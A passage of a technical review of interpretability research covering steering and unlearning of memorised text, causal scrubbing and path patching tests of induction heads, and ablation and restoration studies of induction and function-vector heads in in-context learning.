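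The comparison somewhat favours the altered prompts. The model gets one attempt with the original prompt and about 1,000 with altered ones, and some of the altered prompts contain part of the answer. A model that had never seen the passages would also do better under these conditions, especially on legal notices and other standard text. Huang and colleagues used such models as controls in their transplants, but the stress tests have no such control.

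Predictability cannot explain every case, though. One passage continues with a long hexadecimal identifier. After gradient ascent, the model gave the wrong identifier for the original prompt, but the right one when the prompt's first five characters were dropped. Even the wrong answer contained 21 consecutive characters from the middle of the correct identifier. The model still had much of the string in its weights, although its output for the original prompt was no longer an exact match.

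Neuron pruning withstood the altered prompts better, but the pruned model often broke down and repeated itself. The model's low scores may therefore reflect damaged text generation as much as successful forgetting. A failed extraction is also weaker evidence about storage than a successful one, because no method can rule out that some untested prompt would extract the text.

### Disabling retrieval and erasing content

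A model can stop reciting without any change to its weights. Zhang, Shang and Li (2026), in *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens*, do this by steering, which means adjusting the model's internal states as it generates text. They first compare the model with a reference that has had less exposure to the memorised sequences, for example an early checkpoint. The signal at token $t$ is

$$\omega_t = \log \frac{P_t}{P^{\text{ref}}_t}$$

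where $P_t$ and $P^{\text{ref}}_t$ are the probabilities that the model and the reference give to that token after the preceding text. In "Alice's phone number is 555-0142", both models expect "is", so $\omega_t$ is near zero there. Only the model that has seen the number expects its digits, so $\omega_t$ is high for them. From the internal states at high-signal positions, the researchers calculate two directions, a probe $u$ and a steer $v$. In the version they used for Pythia, the state $h_t$ at one layer then becomes

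$$h'_t = h_t - \beta\,\frac{\max(0,\ u^\top h_t - \epsilon)}{\max(u^\top v,\ 10^{-3})}\,v$$

Nothing happens until the probe's response exceeds the threshold $\epsilon$. Above it, the correction grows with the response, and $\beta$ sets its strength.

Steering reduced memorisation in Pythia-6.9B from 89.31% to 6.96%, about as thoroughly as pruning did in GPT-2 XL. Turning off the steering restores the original model exactly, so the stored text must still be there. Even an almost complete loss of memorisation in a removal test therefore doesn't show that the text was erased.

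The steering was not specific to recitation either. Perplexity in Pythia-6.9B rose from 19.46 to 29.15. In a separate test on Pythia-2.8B, the correction was active at least once in 96.9% of memorised sequences and in 78.4% of ordinary ones. It turned 5.8% of next-token predictions on ordinary text from right to wrong but corrected others, so accuracy fell by only 1.6 points.

Text that appears more often in the training data is harder to suppress. Zhang and colleagues added 100 fictional personal records to the school mathematics data they used to fine-tune Qwen2.5-7B. With three copies of each record, strong steering reduced the share of records that could be extracted in full from 77% to 1%, but mathematics accuracy fell from 61% to 22%. With eight copies, 84% of the records could still be extracted in full, as could every email address.

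Pruning heads is as easy to undo as steering, but we can't learn what the heads do from this, because reopening the gates restores both their outputs and any text stored in their weights. Fine-tuning changes the weights permanently, so it could erase content, but in the stress tests another prompt could often still elicit the passage.

A better test of erasure would compare the unlearned model with a control model that has never seen the passage. Researchers could copy the original model's internal states at one early layer into both models and let each continue. If the unlearned model reproduced more of the passage than the control, its later layers would still contain something specific to that text. Equal performance would be evidence of erasure in those layers, as long as the original model's states were equally compatible with both models.

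## Testing the standard account of induction heads by resampling

Induction, unlike the recitation of memorised text, has a widely accepted explanation, in which a previous-token head and an induction head work together. Researchers can test this explanation by keeping only the computations it requires and computing everything else on an unrelated text. *Causal Scrubbing*, published in 2022 by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, introduced this test and applied it to a small model. The computations in the standard explanation recovered only 35% of what the induction heads contributed.

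### Causal scrubbing

A hypothesis in causal scrubbing specifies which paths through the model matter for a behaviour and, optionally, what each component on those paths computes. This implies which activations the researcher can swap without affecting the behaviour. A path that doesn't matter can carry activations from any other text. If a component computes only whether the first number in the input is greater than 3, its output for an input that starts with 5 can be replaced with its output for one that starts with 8.

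The procedure makes all the permitted swaps at once, choosing the replacements at random, and measures the model's loss. If the hypothesis is right, the loss should barely change. The procedure gives every path from input to output its own copy of the text, because one component's output can feed several later components and matter to only some of them. A hypothesis that every path matters permits no swaps and always passes, so a good hypothesis has to permit many swaps while preserving the loss.

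Redwood Research prefers resampling to zero or mean ablation because it is testing the hypothesis that a path carries no relevant information, not that the model could do without the path. An activation from another text has the usual range of values but is unrelated to the real text. However, a low score may partly reflect wrong information rather than missing information, a problem Li and Janson call spoofing.

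### Queries, keys and values

An attention head decides where to look by comparing a query from the current position with a key from each earlier one, then copies a value from the positions it attends to. With $x_i$ as the residual stream at position $i$, the share of attention that position $i$ pays to position $j$ is

$$A_{ij} = \operatorname{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{(W_Q x_i)^\top (W_K x_j)}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

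where $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are the query and key matrices and $d$ is the length of the query vector. The value is $W_V x_j$.

Suppose a text mentions "Dursley", which the model reads as "D", "urs" and "ley", and later reaches "Durs". According to the textbook account, the head should predict "ley" as follows:

- The query comes from the embedding of the second "urs".
- The key at the first "ley" comes from the previous-token head, which has recorded that "urs" came before.
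- The value comes from the embedding of "ley".

Redwood Research tested the standard account in a two-layer model with eight attention heads per layer and no MLPs. The researchers used attention patterns to identify head 0 in layer 0 as the previous-token head and heads 5 and 6 in layer 1 as induction heads. They measured loss on web text only after tokens for which induction tends to predict better than word-pair frequencies do, whether or not induction gave the right answer in each case.

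The intact model had a loss of 0.160. When the two induction heads received another text and the rest of the model received the real one, the loss rose to 0.213. For a hypothesis that gives loss $L$,

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{0.213 - L}{0.213 - 0.160}$$

A loss of 0.160 would mean that the model typically assigns the correct token a probability of about 85%. That seems too high for such a small model, so the figures may be on a different scale. Rescaling the losses would not change the recovery.

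To test the value hypothesis, the researchers let the real text reach the values only through the embeddings and took the layer-0 heads' contribution from the other text. This recovered 90% of the gap. The equivalent test for queries recovered 51%. The test for keys, in which only the previous token reached them through the previous-token head, recovered 79%. Applying all three restrictions together recovered 35%, which corresponds to a loss of about 0.194.

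Some of the researchers who wrote the original induction heads paper had guessed roughly this score when asked in advance, so the result did not refute a claim that the textbook account was complete.

### Refining the hypothesis

The researchers then added paths to find out what the standard account leaves out. The last column of the table is the product of the three separate scores and is not from their work.

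| Hypothesis | Queries | Keys | Values | All three | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% | 36% |
| Nearby tokens also arrive through all layer-0 heads | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% | 63% |
| Queries and keys use the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% | 77% |
| Four layer-0 heads run normally for queries and keys | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% | 92% |
| Three of these heads simplified for queries, keys as in the three-token version | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% | 86% |
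| Exceptions added for the previous-token head | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% | 88% |

The largest improvement came from the layer-0 heads. Many of them attend partly to the current token and so add a transformed copy of it to the residual stream, which the induction heads seem to read as well as the embedding. In this test, the layer-0 heads' attention patterns still came from the other text, so the induction heads could use only what the layer-0 heads pass on regardless of context.

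Extending the match to three tokens raised recovery from 62% to 76%. An induction head is apparently more active when the text before the current token matches too, as in "XAB … XA". *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs* (2024) also distinguishes induction heads that specialise in long matches from those that specialise in short ones.

The hypothesis with 91% recovery is less informative than the one with 86%. It lets the previous-token head and three others process the real text without restriction, so it hardly explains what they do. The other three heads mostly attend to the current token or earlier copies of it. Since every copy has the same embedding, attending to an earlier one gives the same output as attending to the current one. The 86% hypothesis therefore treats these three heads as if they always attended to the current token.

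The 89% figure in the introduction to the detailed results comes from a further refinement in the researchers' appendix. The previous-token head does not always attend to the previous token. In "I've", it skips the apostrophe and attends from "ve" to "I". The researchers wrote a simple rule that classifies positions as typical or atypical, and allowed swaps of attention patterns only within each class. They describe this rule as clearly somewhat wrong, since it treats different exceptions alike.

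### Why small omissions compound

In every row, the combined score is within two percentage points of the product of the individual scores. For the textbook account, the product is $0.51 \times 0.79 \times 0.90 \approx 0.36$, and the measured score is 0.35. If the three shortfalls of 49, 21 and 10 points had added up, recovery would have been 20%. If only the weakest part had mattered, it would have been 51%.

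The head's design may explain why its parts behave like factors. To copy the right token, the head needs a matching query and key, and the amount it copies is the attention multiplied by the value. If an incomplete query halves the attention on the right token and an incomplete value preserves 90% of the signal, 45% of the signal remains. This is like an AND gate whose inputs can be partly right. The scores may not multiply exactly, because the softmax and the loss are nonlinear.

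The evidence for multiplication rather than addition comes mainly from the first row, because the two rules give almost the same answer when the omissions are small. In the 86% row, for example, adding the shortfalls gives 85%. The two rules also nearly agree in Redwood Research's other test, on a small transformer that checks whether brackets are balanced. Two parts of the explanation recovered 88% and 84% separately and 72% together. Multiplying gives 74%, and adding the shortfalls gives 72%.

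Testing the parts separately makes an explanation look better than it is. Each separate test leaves the head's other two inputs intact, while the combined test rebuilds the mechanism from the hypothesis alone. If a mechanism had ten parts whose effects multiplied, and a hypothesis captured 90% of each, the rebuilt mechanism would recover only 35%. A circuit for memorised text might fall short in restoration for the same reason, even if no single large component is missing.

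### Path patching

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, repeated the test on what appears to be the same model, with a stricter score. Path patching is a simpler form of causal scrubbing. It specifies which paths matter but not what their components compute, and it feeds one other text to all the unimportant paths. For each token, the researchers took the absolute difference between the patched and the original loss:

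$$\text{proportion explained} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,|L_{\text{patched}} - L_{\text{original}}|}{\mathbb{E}\,|L_{\text{baseline}} - L_{\text{original}}|}$$

In the baseline, the induction heads receive a different text. A hypothesis scores 100% only if it reproduces the loss on every token, not just on average.

The absolute value matters when induction gives the wrong answer. In an article that mentions the "Newport Folk Festival" and then the "Newport Jazz Festival", the original model predicts "Folk" after the second "Newport". A patched model that is worse at induction has a lower loss on "Jazz". Averaging the loss would count this in the hypothesis's favour, whereas taking the absolute difference counts it as an error.

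Using all tokens rather than a selection suited to induction, they obtained these scores for the textbook account:

| Score | Queries | Keys | Values | All three | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery of average loss | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% | 36% |
| Proportion of per-token loss explained | 48.7% | 53.3% | 64.1% | 28.2% | 17% |

The textbook account again scores lower than any of its parts, but its score is now well above the product of the parts' scores. The close match with the product in the scrubbing results therefore does not hold for induction heads in general. One possible reason for the difference is that two omissions can shift the loss on the same token in opposite directions, so that each counts as an error when tested separately but they partly cancel when combined.

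Refining the account to include nearby tokens that arrive through the layer-0 heads raised the combined score to 48.6%, and matching the last three tokens raised it to 55.2%. Three tokens was the shortest window that worked well.

Much of the remaining error came from head 5 in layer 1, which, besides doing induction, promotes words such as "Newport" because they have appeared before, even if the preceding text doesn't match. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues call this parroting. The paper's table of errors implies that the three-token hypothesis explained 76% of the effect on tokens suited to induction but only 46% on uncommon words that had already occurred. These percentages are rough, because the same table implies 44% for the full data rather than the 55.2% reported elsewhere. Adding the paths that parroting needs raised the score to 73.5%.

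So part of the original shortfall arises because the head also does something besides induction, not because the account of induction is wrong. The researchers also give an example in which induction and memory produce the same word. In the lyrics of "Call Me Maybe", the small model predicts "bad" only when the line "I missed you so" is repeated. GPT-NeoX-20B, a much larger model, has memorised the song and can predict the word the first time.

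### Objections to the recovery score

The score can be negative, if the hypothesis gives a higher loss than the baseline, or above 100%, if it gives a lower loss than the original model. The *Causal scrubbing* appendix describes it as an aid for comparing losses. Some months after publication, one of Redwood's researchers commented, "I don't really know what those numbers mean." He would have taken a score of 95% as evidence that an explanation was basically correct, but he couldn't tell whether one with a much lower score was mostly right or nearly useless. He suggested judging explanations by whether they help with a practical task, such as constructing inputs that make the model fail. In reply to his later review of the work, another researcher said that explanations of small models trained on modular arithmetic had held up quite well, so low scores are not inevitable.

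Errors can also cancel in the average. Suppose a model should output 1 when exactly one of two random bits is 1, but it always returns the first bit, so it is right half the time. The false hypothesis that it reads only the second bit permits random swaps of the first. The model is still right half the time after these swaps, so recovery is 100%. The per-token score of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues would reveal the error because individual outputs change.

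Redwood Research nevertheless preferred the average loss, because matching every output would also require explaining random noise. Matching outputs doesn't guarantee a complete explanation either. If a model computes $\sin x + \sin x - \sin x$, a hypothesis that includes only one $\sin x$ term reproduces every output but omits two of the three terms.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add that if identical components decide an output by majority vote, any majority of them scores 100%. A circuit can therefore score highly under both methods, as it can on other faithfulness scores, even if it leaves out backup components.

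Hypotheses that describe the same calculation differently can get the same score. For positive numbers, $1/a < 1/b$ and $a > b$ always give the same answer, so scrubbing cannot distinguish between them if the hypothesis treats the calculation as a single step. Scrubbing can test intermediate steps, such as taking reciprocals, if the hypothesis specifies them. This matters less for the induction results, because the hypotheses specify separate sources for queries, keys and values.

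One proposed remedy for cancellation is to search for the most damaging swaps the hypothesis permits instead of choosing them at random. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) uses a similar idea. It splits a model's weight matrices into small components and estimates which ones matter for each token. The unimportant ones should be removable in any combination, wholly or partly, so the method uses gradient ascent to look for the combinations that do the most damage. This test is much stricter than removing them all at once, because their effects might then cancel.

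### Tests from 2025 and 2026

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a November survey, still describes previous-token and induction heads as sufficient for induction in a two-layer attention-only model. This is true in that two such heads can perform induction, but in the web-trained model that Redwood tested, they did not account for most of what the induction heads contributed.

Models trained only on copying tasks fit the textbook account much better. In *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, Christensen and Smith (2025) trained a two-layer model with one head per layer to find an earlier marker and output the token after it. They split its weights into small components and kept only those that seemed to matter for each input. The reduced model's predictions were almost identical to the original's, with a divergence of about 0.0001, and the components formed the expected two-step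 circuit. *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026) also reports this two-step structure in models trained to match and copy.

Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, went further and trained the textbook mechanism by itself. In their simplified transformer, 19 numbers describe everything the weights can learn, and three of them make up the induction head. When the other 16 were fixed at zero, the head still emerged, slightly sooner than when all 19 were trained. This strongly demonstrates that the mechanism is sufficient in their setup, but the task only requires looking up a label, and the design keeps the outputs of different layers separate. In a web-trained model, the heads have other uses, and the layer-0 outputs all mix in one residual stream.

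Training on ordinary text brings back some of the extra paths. Catruna and Radoi (2026), in *Induction in Both Directions*, trained small attention-only diffusion models, which fill in masked tokens using the text on both sides. One layer-0 head records the token to the left of the mask, and another the token to the right. In one model, mean-ablating each head separately lowered the induction score of 3.59 by 2.10 and 2.11. The drops sum to more than the full score because both heads support the same copying step.

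The models also matched more than the adjacent tokens. The score was 2.28 with one matching neighbour on each side of the mask and 4.29 with two, and longer matches added almost nothing. The queries also depended on layer-0 heads, but this task requires that because every mask has the same embedding. Catruna and Radoi did not measure how much of the score the circuit could recover alone, so their ablations support the claim that it is important but not that it is sufficient.

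Resampling remains a difficult standard to meet for natural language. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes models trained with mostly zero weights to make their circuits easier to understand. The paper validates these circuits with mean ablation but acknowledges that they are not fully faithful by the standards of causal scrubbing. In early tests, even one of causal scrubbing's two conditions was much harder to meet than the mean-ablation test.

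In a production model, the matching seems to involve meanings as well as tokens. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a second "Aunt" with "Sally". The relevant heads attend both to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles. Removing the aunt-or-uncle signal from the keys of 3–10% of the model's heads stopped the copying, and the model predicted generic aunt names instead. This is a removal test, so it doesn't show how much of the behaviour these matches could restore.

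## Ablating and re-inserting the heads behind in-context learning

In-context learning is a model's ability to use its prompt to predict what comes next, such as by picking up a task from a few examples. Researchers first credited most of it to induction heads, largely because removing these heads from small models reduced it. Later removal tests pointed to a second kind of head. Researchers can also add the output of this second kind while the model processes a prompt without examples, to test whether this restores the behaviour.

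### The evidence from 2022

Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in large models. They measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts late tokens than early ones:

$$\text{token-loss difference} = L_{50} - L_{500}$$

Here $L_n$ is the average loss at the $n$th token. In models with at least two layers, this difference rose from under 0.15 to about 0.4 in a short window early in training, just as induction heads formed. The shared timing is only a correlation, but two other experiments were causal.

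In one experiment, the researchers changed the architecture so that each head's keys blended the current token with the previous one. This gives a one-layer model the information it normally lacks for induction, and one-layer models with this change did acquire in-context learning. The experiment resembles a restoration test, except that it required training new models.

In one experiment, Olsson and colleagues knocked out attention heads one at a time. In small models without MLPs, almost all in-context learning appeared to come from the induction heads. They considered the ablation evidence strong for these models and weaker for small models with MLPs. They ran no ablations on their large models, so their evidence for those models was correlational.

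The ablations zeroed a head's output but kept all later attention patterns as they were in the intact model. A previous-token head works mainly by shaping the induction head's attention pattern, so this method would hide most of its contribution. The in-context learning score can also mislead because it is the difference between the loss at token 50 and the loss at token 500. Suppose these losses are 3.0 and 2.6, and an ablation raises them to 3.5 and 3.0. The score improves from 0.4 to 0.5 although the model has become worse at both positions. Ablating most of the other heads did raise the score.

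### Induction heads and function-vector heads

*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compares induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Function-vector heads carry information about the task that the examples demonstrate, such as naming a country's capital.

To score induction, they used the usual repeated random sequence, here 50 tokens long. A head's score is the average share of attention that each token in the second half pays to the token after its first occurrence. To score function-vector heads, they took prompts with ten examples and shuffled the answers, so that the examples no longer showed the task. They then restored one head at a time:

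$$S_{FV}(a) = P(y \mid \tilde p,\ a := \bar a^t) - P(y \mid \tilde p)$$

In this formula, $\tilde p$ is the shuffled prompt, $y$ is the correct answer, and $\bar a^t$ is the head's average output on intact prompts for task $t$. Function-vector heads are therefore the heads that score well on a denoising test.

Yin and Steinhardt then tested both induction heads and function-vector heads by removing them. They mean-ablated between 1% and 20% of the heads, starting with the highest scores, and measured accuracy on 19 tasks that they had not used for scoring. Removing function-vector heads generally reduced accuracy more, and the gap widened with model size. In the smallest model, removing either kind had similar effects.

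The token-loss difference gave the opposite result. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads reduced it more than removing function-vector heads did, although this gap narrowed as models grew. The two papers disagree less than they seem to, because they measured different abilities. Copying helps a model predict a name that recurs in a long document more than it helps with the capital of a new country, since that capital does not appear in the examples.

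*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) reports the same contrast between the two measures in three more models. Removing induction heads did more damage at later positions in the text, while the damage from removing function-vector heads largely levelled off. Models that gained layers during training or used the same layers repeatedly relied more on induction heads than an ordinary model did.

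### Heads that do both jobs

Removing induction heads reduced few-shot accuracy more than removing random heads did, but this doesn't by itself show that the model relies on copying, because heads' induction and function-vector scores are correlated. The top 2% of function-vector heads typically rank around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, so ablating the top 10% of induction heads also removes many of the best function-vector heads. Accuracy may then drop because the model lost information about the task.

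Yin and Steinhardt therefore repeated the ablations, but kept the top 2% of function-vector heads when removing induction heads, and vice versa. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing the remaining induction heads did about as little damage as removing random heads. Removing the remaining function-vector heads still lowered accuracy substantially.

This is good evidence that pure copying heads matter little for these tasks. It is weaker evidence about heads that act as both induction and function-vector heads, because the control excludes the strongest of them from both ablations. The comparison also somewhat favours function-vector heads, because Yin and Steinhardt selected them by their effect on the correct answer but selected induction heads by where they attend in random text.

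Removal can also lead researchers to credit the wrong heads when one kind of head depends on another. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) describes context-matching heads, which help a model infer hidden rules in sequences of tokens. Zeroing them sharply reduced the model's accuracy, but it also made the induction heads attend less accurately. Some of the drop may therefore have come through the induction heads, which the researchers had not ablated.

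Induction heads may matter more during training than afterwards. In the Pythia models, they appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, when few-shot accuracy also began to rise. Function-vector heads appeared around step 16,000, and many of them had started out as induction heads. Yin and Steinhardt speculate that induction helps models learn the function-vector mechanism, but ablating heads in the finished model cannot test this.

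### Training for stronger induction

If induction heads drive in-context learning, training a model to copy more might make it better at learning from examples. Sabry and Belz (2025) tested this in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, using models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters. They inserted snippets into the training text, each with 20 random tokens followed by the same 20 tokens. The snippets became rarer as training went on. Every model of a given size got the same amount of compute, so the snippets replaced some natural text.

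The snippets did not reliably improve few-shot performance. On 19 short tasks of the kind used to study function vectors, the largest model did best when trained on natural text alone. Sabry and Belz then ablated the strongest induction head in each layer and, for comparison, the same number of random heads. The table shows the percentage change in score on these tasks. The "difference" columns, which are not in the paper, subtract the effect of removing random heads.

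| Parameters | Natural text: induction heads | Natural text: random heads | Difference | With snippets: induction heads | With snippets: random heads | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 billion | −22.6 | +17.0 | −39.6 | −4.9 | +7.3 | −12.2 |
| 0.5 billion | −14.6 | −4.2 | −10.4 | −10.3 | +3.8 | −14.1 |
| 1 billion | −19.5 | −4.0 | −15.5 | −14.5 | −2.6 | −11.9 |

Sabry and Belz conclude that the snippets made induction more visible but less necessary, perhaps because several heads learned to do the same job. The first two columns for each kind of training support this at every size. After subtracting the random control, however, the middle-sized model relied more on its induction heads when trained with snippets. In the smallest model, a random ablation improved performance by 17%, which also suggests a lot of noise.

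At 1 billion parameters, the model trained on natural text had the earliest clear peak in induction scores and the higher early peaks. This model, with the stronger induction signature, also relied more on the ablated heads. The evidence that a stronger signature can go with weaker reliance comes mainly from the smallest model. The ablated heads may also have included some that carry function vectors, so the results do not isolate copying.

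### Redundancy among induction heads

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) ran both tests on the same heads in *What needs to go right for an induction head?* They trained a two-layer attention-only model to label a handwritten character after seeing two labelled examples, one of them from the same class. The labels changed from prompt to prompt, so the model had to read them from the examples. It reached 99.99% accuracy, and all eight heads in the second layer showed some induction behaviour.

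Removing the strongest head left accuracy at about 98%, and removing any other head had almost no effect. Accuracy was also about 98% when the researchers switched off every second-layer head except the strongest. Guessing between the two labels in the prompt would give 50%. If the model does no better than that with all eight heads off, then removing the strongest head lowers accuracy by about 2 points, while restoring it alone raises accuracy by at least 48.

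This is the reverse of the pattern in memorised text, where removal has the larger effect. The heads behave like inputs to an OR gate, at least when measured by accuracy. Singh and colleagues describe the heads' effects as additive, which could also be right, because accuracy cannot rise above 100%. If each head adds to the logit of the correct label and a few heads are enough to make that logit the highest, removing one head will hardly change accuracy. This differs from self-repair, since no head has to change its output to compensate.

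Singh and colleagues warn that knock-outs alone can make a working part of a model look irrelevant, and this also applies to tests in language models. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) zeroed the single strongest induction head in several small models and measured copying. Zeroing the head clearly reduced copying in OPT-125M and Pythia-160M but had a weak effect in the GPT-2 family. Redundancy could explain the weak results, but removing the MLP in the same layer often reduced copying at least as much as removing the head. In Pythia-70M, copying fell by 2.16 without the MLP and by 1.41 without the head.

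The model did not need several induction heads, even during training. When Singh and colleagues kept only one second-layer head active from the start, the model still learned the task almost perfectly, though slightly more slowly.

They also used clamping, which means holding chosen activations at fixed values throughout training. By supplying the finished output of one part, researchers can see how the remaining parts learn. A toy model shows the idea:

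$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac12 \sum_{i,j,k} \big(a_i^* b_j^* c_k^* - a_i b_j c_k\big)^2$$

The starred vectors are the targets. The gradient for $a$ contains the product of $b$ and $c$, so when all three are small, none of them changes quickly. The loss stays flat for a while and then drops suddenly. If we clamp $b$ and $c$ at their final values, $a$ approaches its target smoothly from the start.

The transformer's sudden improvement seems to come from three interacting parts, which record the previous token, match the query to the right key, and copy the label. Clamping all but one of these parts made the drop in loss much smoother. All three parts are needed, but heads that perform the same part can replace each other. The removal and restoration tests can therefore disagree in either direction on the same mechanism, depending on which components the researcher selects.

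### Adding a function vector to a prompt

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, introduced the method of scoring heads that Yin and Steinhardt later used. The top-scoring heads mostly attend to the answers in the examples. This resembles induction, although not all of these heads show the same pattern on other repeated text. As Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) describe the procedure in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, one averages each head's output over prompts that the model answers correctly, then sums the averages over the set of selected heads $A$:

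$$v_t = \sum_{a \in A} \bar a^t, \qquad h_\ell \leftarrow h_\ell + \alpha\, v_t$$

The first expression is the function vector for task $t$. The second adds it, multiplied by a chosen strength $\alpha$, to the residual stream $h_\ell$ at one layer while the model processes another prompt. Todd and colleagues found that this can make models such as GPT-J perform the task on an unrelated prompt. For example, a vector from country–capital pairs should lead the model to answer a country's name with its capital.

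This is a looser test than activation patching. The researcher adds the vector to the existing activations instead of replacing them, inserts all the heads' outputs at one layer even if the heads are in different layers, and can increase the vector's strength. Success shows that the vector can make the model perform the task, but the size of the effect need not match what the heads contribute in a normal run.

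Yin and Steinhardt tested restoration as well as removal. They summed the outputs of the top 2% of function-vector heads and added the result a third of the way through the model, on prompts with shuffled answers. Averaged over 40 tasks, this recovered most of the accuracy on intact prompts in nearly all the models, so the two tests agree in those models. The exception was Pythia-2.8B, where removing the heads damaged performance but adding the vector did not restore it well. Shuffled prompts are a fairly easy test of restoration, since they still show the format and the kind of answer the task requires.

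Prompts without any examples can also give large effects. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) tested Gemma 2 2B on two rules, one in which the third item repeats the first (ABA) and one in which it repeats the second (ABB). The researchers took the vector from prompts with ten examples and then ablated other heads to find out what its effect depends on:

| Prompt without examples | ABA accuracy | ABB accuracy |
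|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1% | 11% |
| Function vector added | 86% | 89% |
| Vector added, rule-inferring heads ablated | 65% | 89% |
| Vector added, readout heads ablated | 13% | 29% |

Random vectors of the same size reduced accuracy to 0.5%, so the gains are not due to a general disturbance. Removing the heads that read out the answer eliminated 73 of the 85 points gained for ABA and 60 of the 78 for ABB. The vector is therefore sufficient only when those later heads work. The experiment also used a strength of 25, so it doesn't show that the heads' normal output would have been enough.

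Adding more heads to the vector does not always help. *Multimodal Function Vectors for Visual Relations* (2025) reports that in a model that processes images and text, accuracy without examples peaked when the vector combined 6 to 12 heads. It gradually declined as more were added, which the paper attributes to less informative heads. Some heads may also work against the task. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) divides function-vector heads into writers, which promote the task's answer, and cancellers, which oppose it.

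Cancellers can also hide the effect of removal. In one setting with a 410-million-parameter model, zeroing the writers lowered the output score by 0.25, and zeroing the cancellers raised it by 0.29. Zeroing all the function-vector heads together left the score practically unchanged, so a researcher who ran only that test might have concluded that these heads do nothing. Mean-ablating the whole group, however, lowered the score by 0.17.

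### Off-by-one addition

In the prompt "1+1=3, 2+2=5, 3+3=?", a model should answer 7 if it learns from the examples and 6 if it follows ordinary arithmetic. In *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, Ye, Jia and Ren (2025) studied this task in Gemma 2 9B and found a circuit that resembles induction. Previous-token heads seem to register that each answer in the examples differs from the expected sum. Later heads, which the researchers call function induction heads, retrieve this difference and apply it to the new sum. A third group of heads helps produce the final answer.

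The clean run uses off-by-one examples, and the corrupted run uses correct sums. When the researchers replaced the outputs of six function induction heads with those from the corrupted run, accuracy on off-by-one addition fell from 86% to 0%, and accuracy on ordinary addition rose to 100%. Zero and mean ablation gave the same result. In the memorisation experiments, by contrast, removal often displaced the old token without promoting the intended one. The results may differ because the model has already learned ordinary addition and reverts to it when the heads are removed.

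For restoration, Ye and colleagues kept the whole circuit of 18 heads and knocked out the rest. They measured the logit of the ordinary sum minus that of the off-by-one answer:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{7.17 - 0.56}{7.17 - (-1.26)} = 78.4\%$$

The average logit difference is 7.17 in the corrupted run, −1.26 in the clean run and 0.56 for the circuit alone. The circuit recovers more than three quarters of the gap between the two runs, but the positive value means it still favours the ordinary sum on average, so it might look much worse if measured by accuracy. Adding six more heads raised faithfulness to 89%, which corresponds to a logit difference of about −0.3 and slightly favours the off-by-one answer.

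Ablating six heads was therefore enough to remove the behaviour, but re-inserting 18 did not fully restore it. The two results use different metrics, so their sizes can't be compared directly. Adding heads did improve the result, which suggests the original circuit was incomplete. Ye and colleagues had left out heads whose individual effect on the output was below 2%.

To see what each head contributes, they added its output to simple prompts such as "2=2, 3=?". For an input $x$, one head promoted $x+1$, another promoted all digits greater than $x$, a third suppressed $x$, and a fourth suppressed $x-1$. The combined output of nine heads favoured $x+1$. Three of the nine, including the two that suppressed digits, had been too weak in the original search to count as part of the circuit. Restoring heads can therefore reveal contributions that are easy to miss when removing heads one at a time.

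Removing the same six heads also greatly reduced accuracy on other tasks that add a shift to a familiar answer, such as moving each letter two places along the alphabet. Accuracy did not always fall to zero, so other heads must also help. In Llama 2 7B, the function induction heads lie in layers 29 to 31, while the top ten function-vector heads all lie before layer 20. Ye and colleagues think function induction heads may be a special case of the function-vector mechanism, used when a task needs a second step late in the model.

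### Transfer between input formats

A vector that represents a task should work whether the model answers freely or chooses from a list. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, February 2026) tested this for seven relations, such as antonyms and plurals, in four models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. It used open questions in English and in another language, and multiple-choice questions in English. For the same relation, function vectors from open questions were nearly orthogonal to those from multiple-choice questions, so they pointed in almost unrelated directions.

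The researchers also looked for heads whose outputs for the same relation were similar in every format. They summed these heads' outputs to form concept vectors. The two sets hardly overlapped. The top ten heads of each kind had none in common in three of the models and one in common in the fourth.

To test steering, they used English prompts that mixed antonyms with translations into French. In one example, Llama 3.1 70B had to respond to "salty". Unsteered, it gave the start of the French translation a probability of 49% and "sweet" only 2%. The table shows which tokens gained most when the researchers added antonym vectors from each format, in percentage points:

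| Format the vector came from | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| English, open | "sweet" +56 | "sweet" +49 |
| French, open | "su" +31, "dou" +27 | "sweet" +54 |
| English, multiple choice | Opening bracket +53 | "sweet" +35 |

The tokens "su" and "dou" begin French words for "sweet". The function vector from French prompts therefore transferred both the relation and the language, while the one from multiple-choice prompts mostly transferred the format. Across tasks, function vectors usually had the larger effect when the formats matched, and concept vectors were more consistent when the formats differed.

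It is still possible that the same heads matter in every format but carry different content. Opiełka and colleagues tested this by patching single heads between formats in Llama 3.1 70B. The effect is the increase in the probability of the correct answer from the most effective head:

| Clean activations from | Patched into | Largest effect | Top five heads shared with the function vector |
|---|---|---|---|
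| French, open | English, open | 0.41 | 4 |
| English, open | French, open | 0.22 | 4 |
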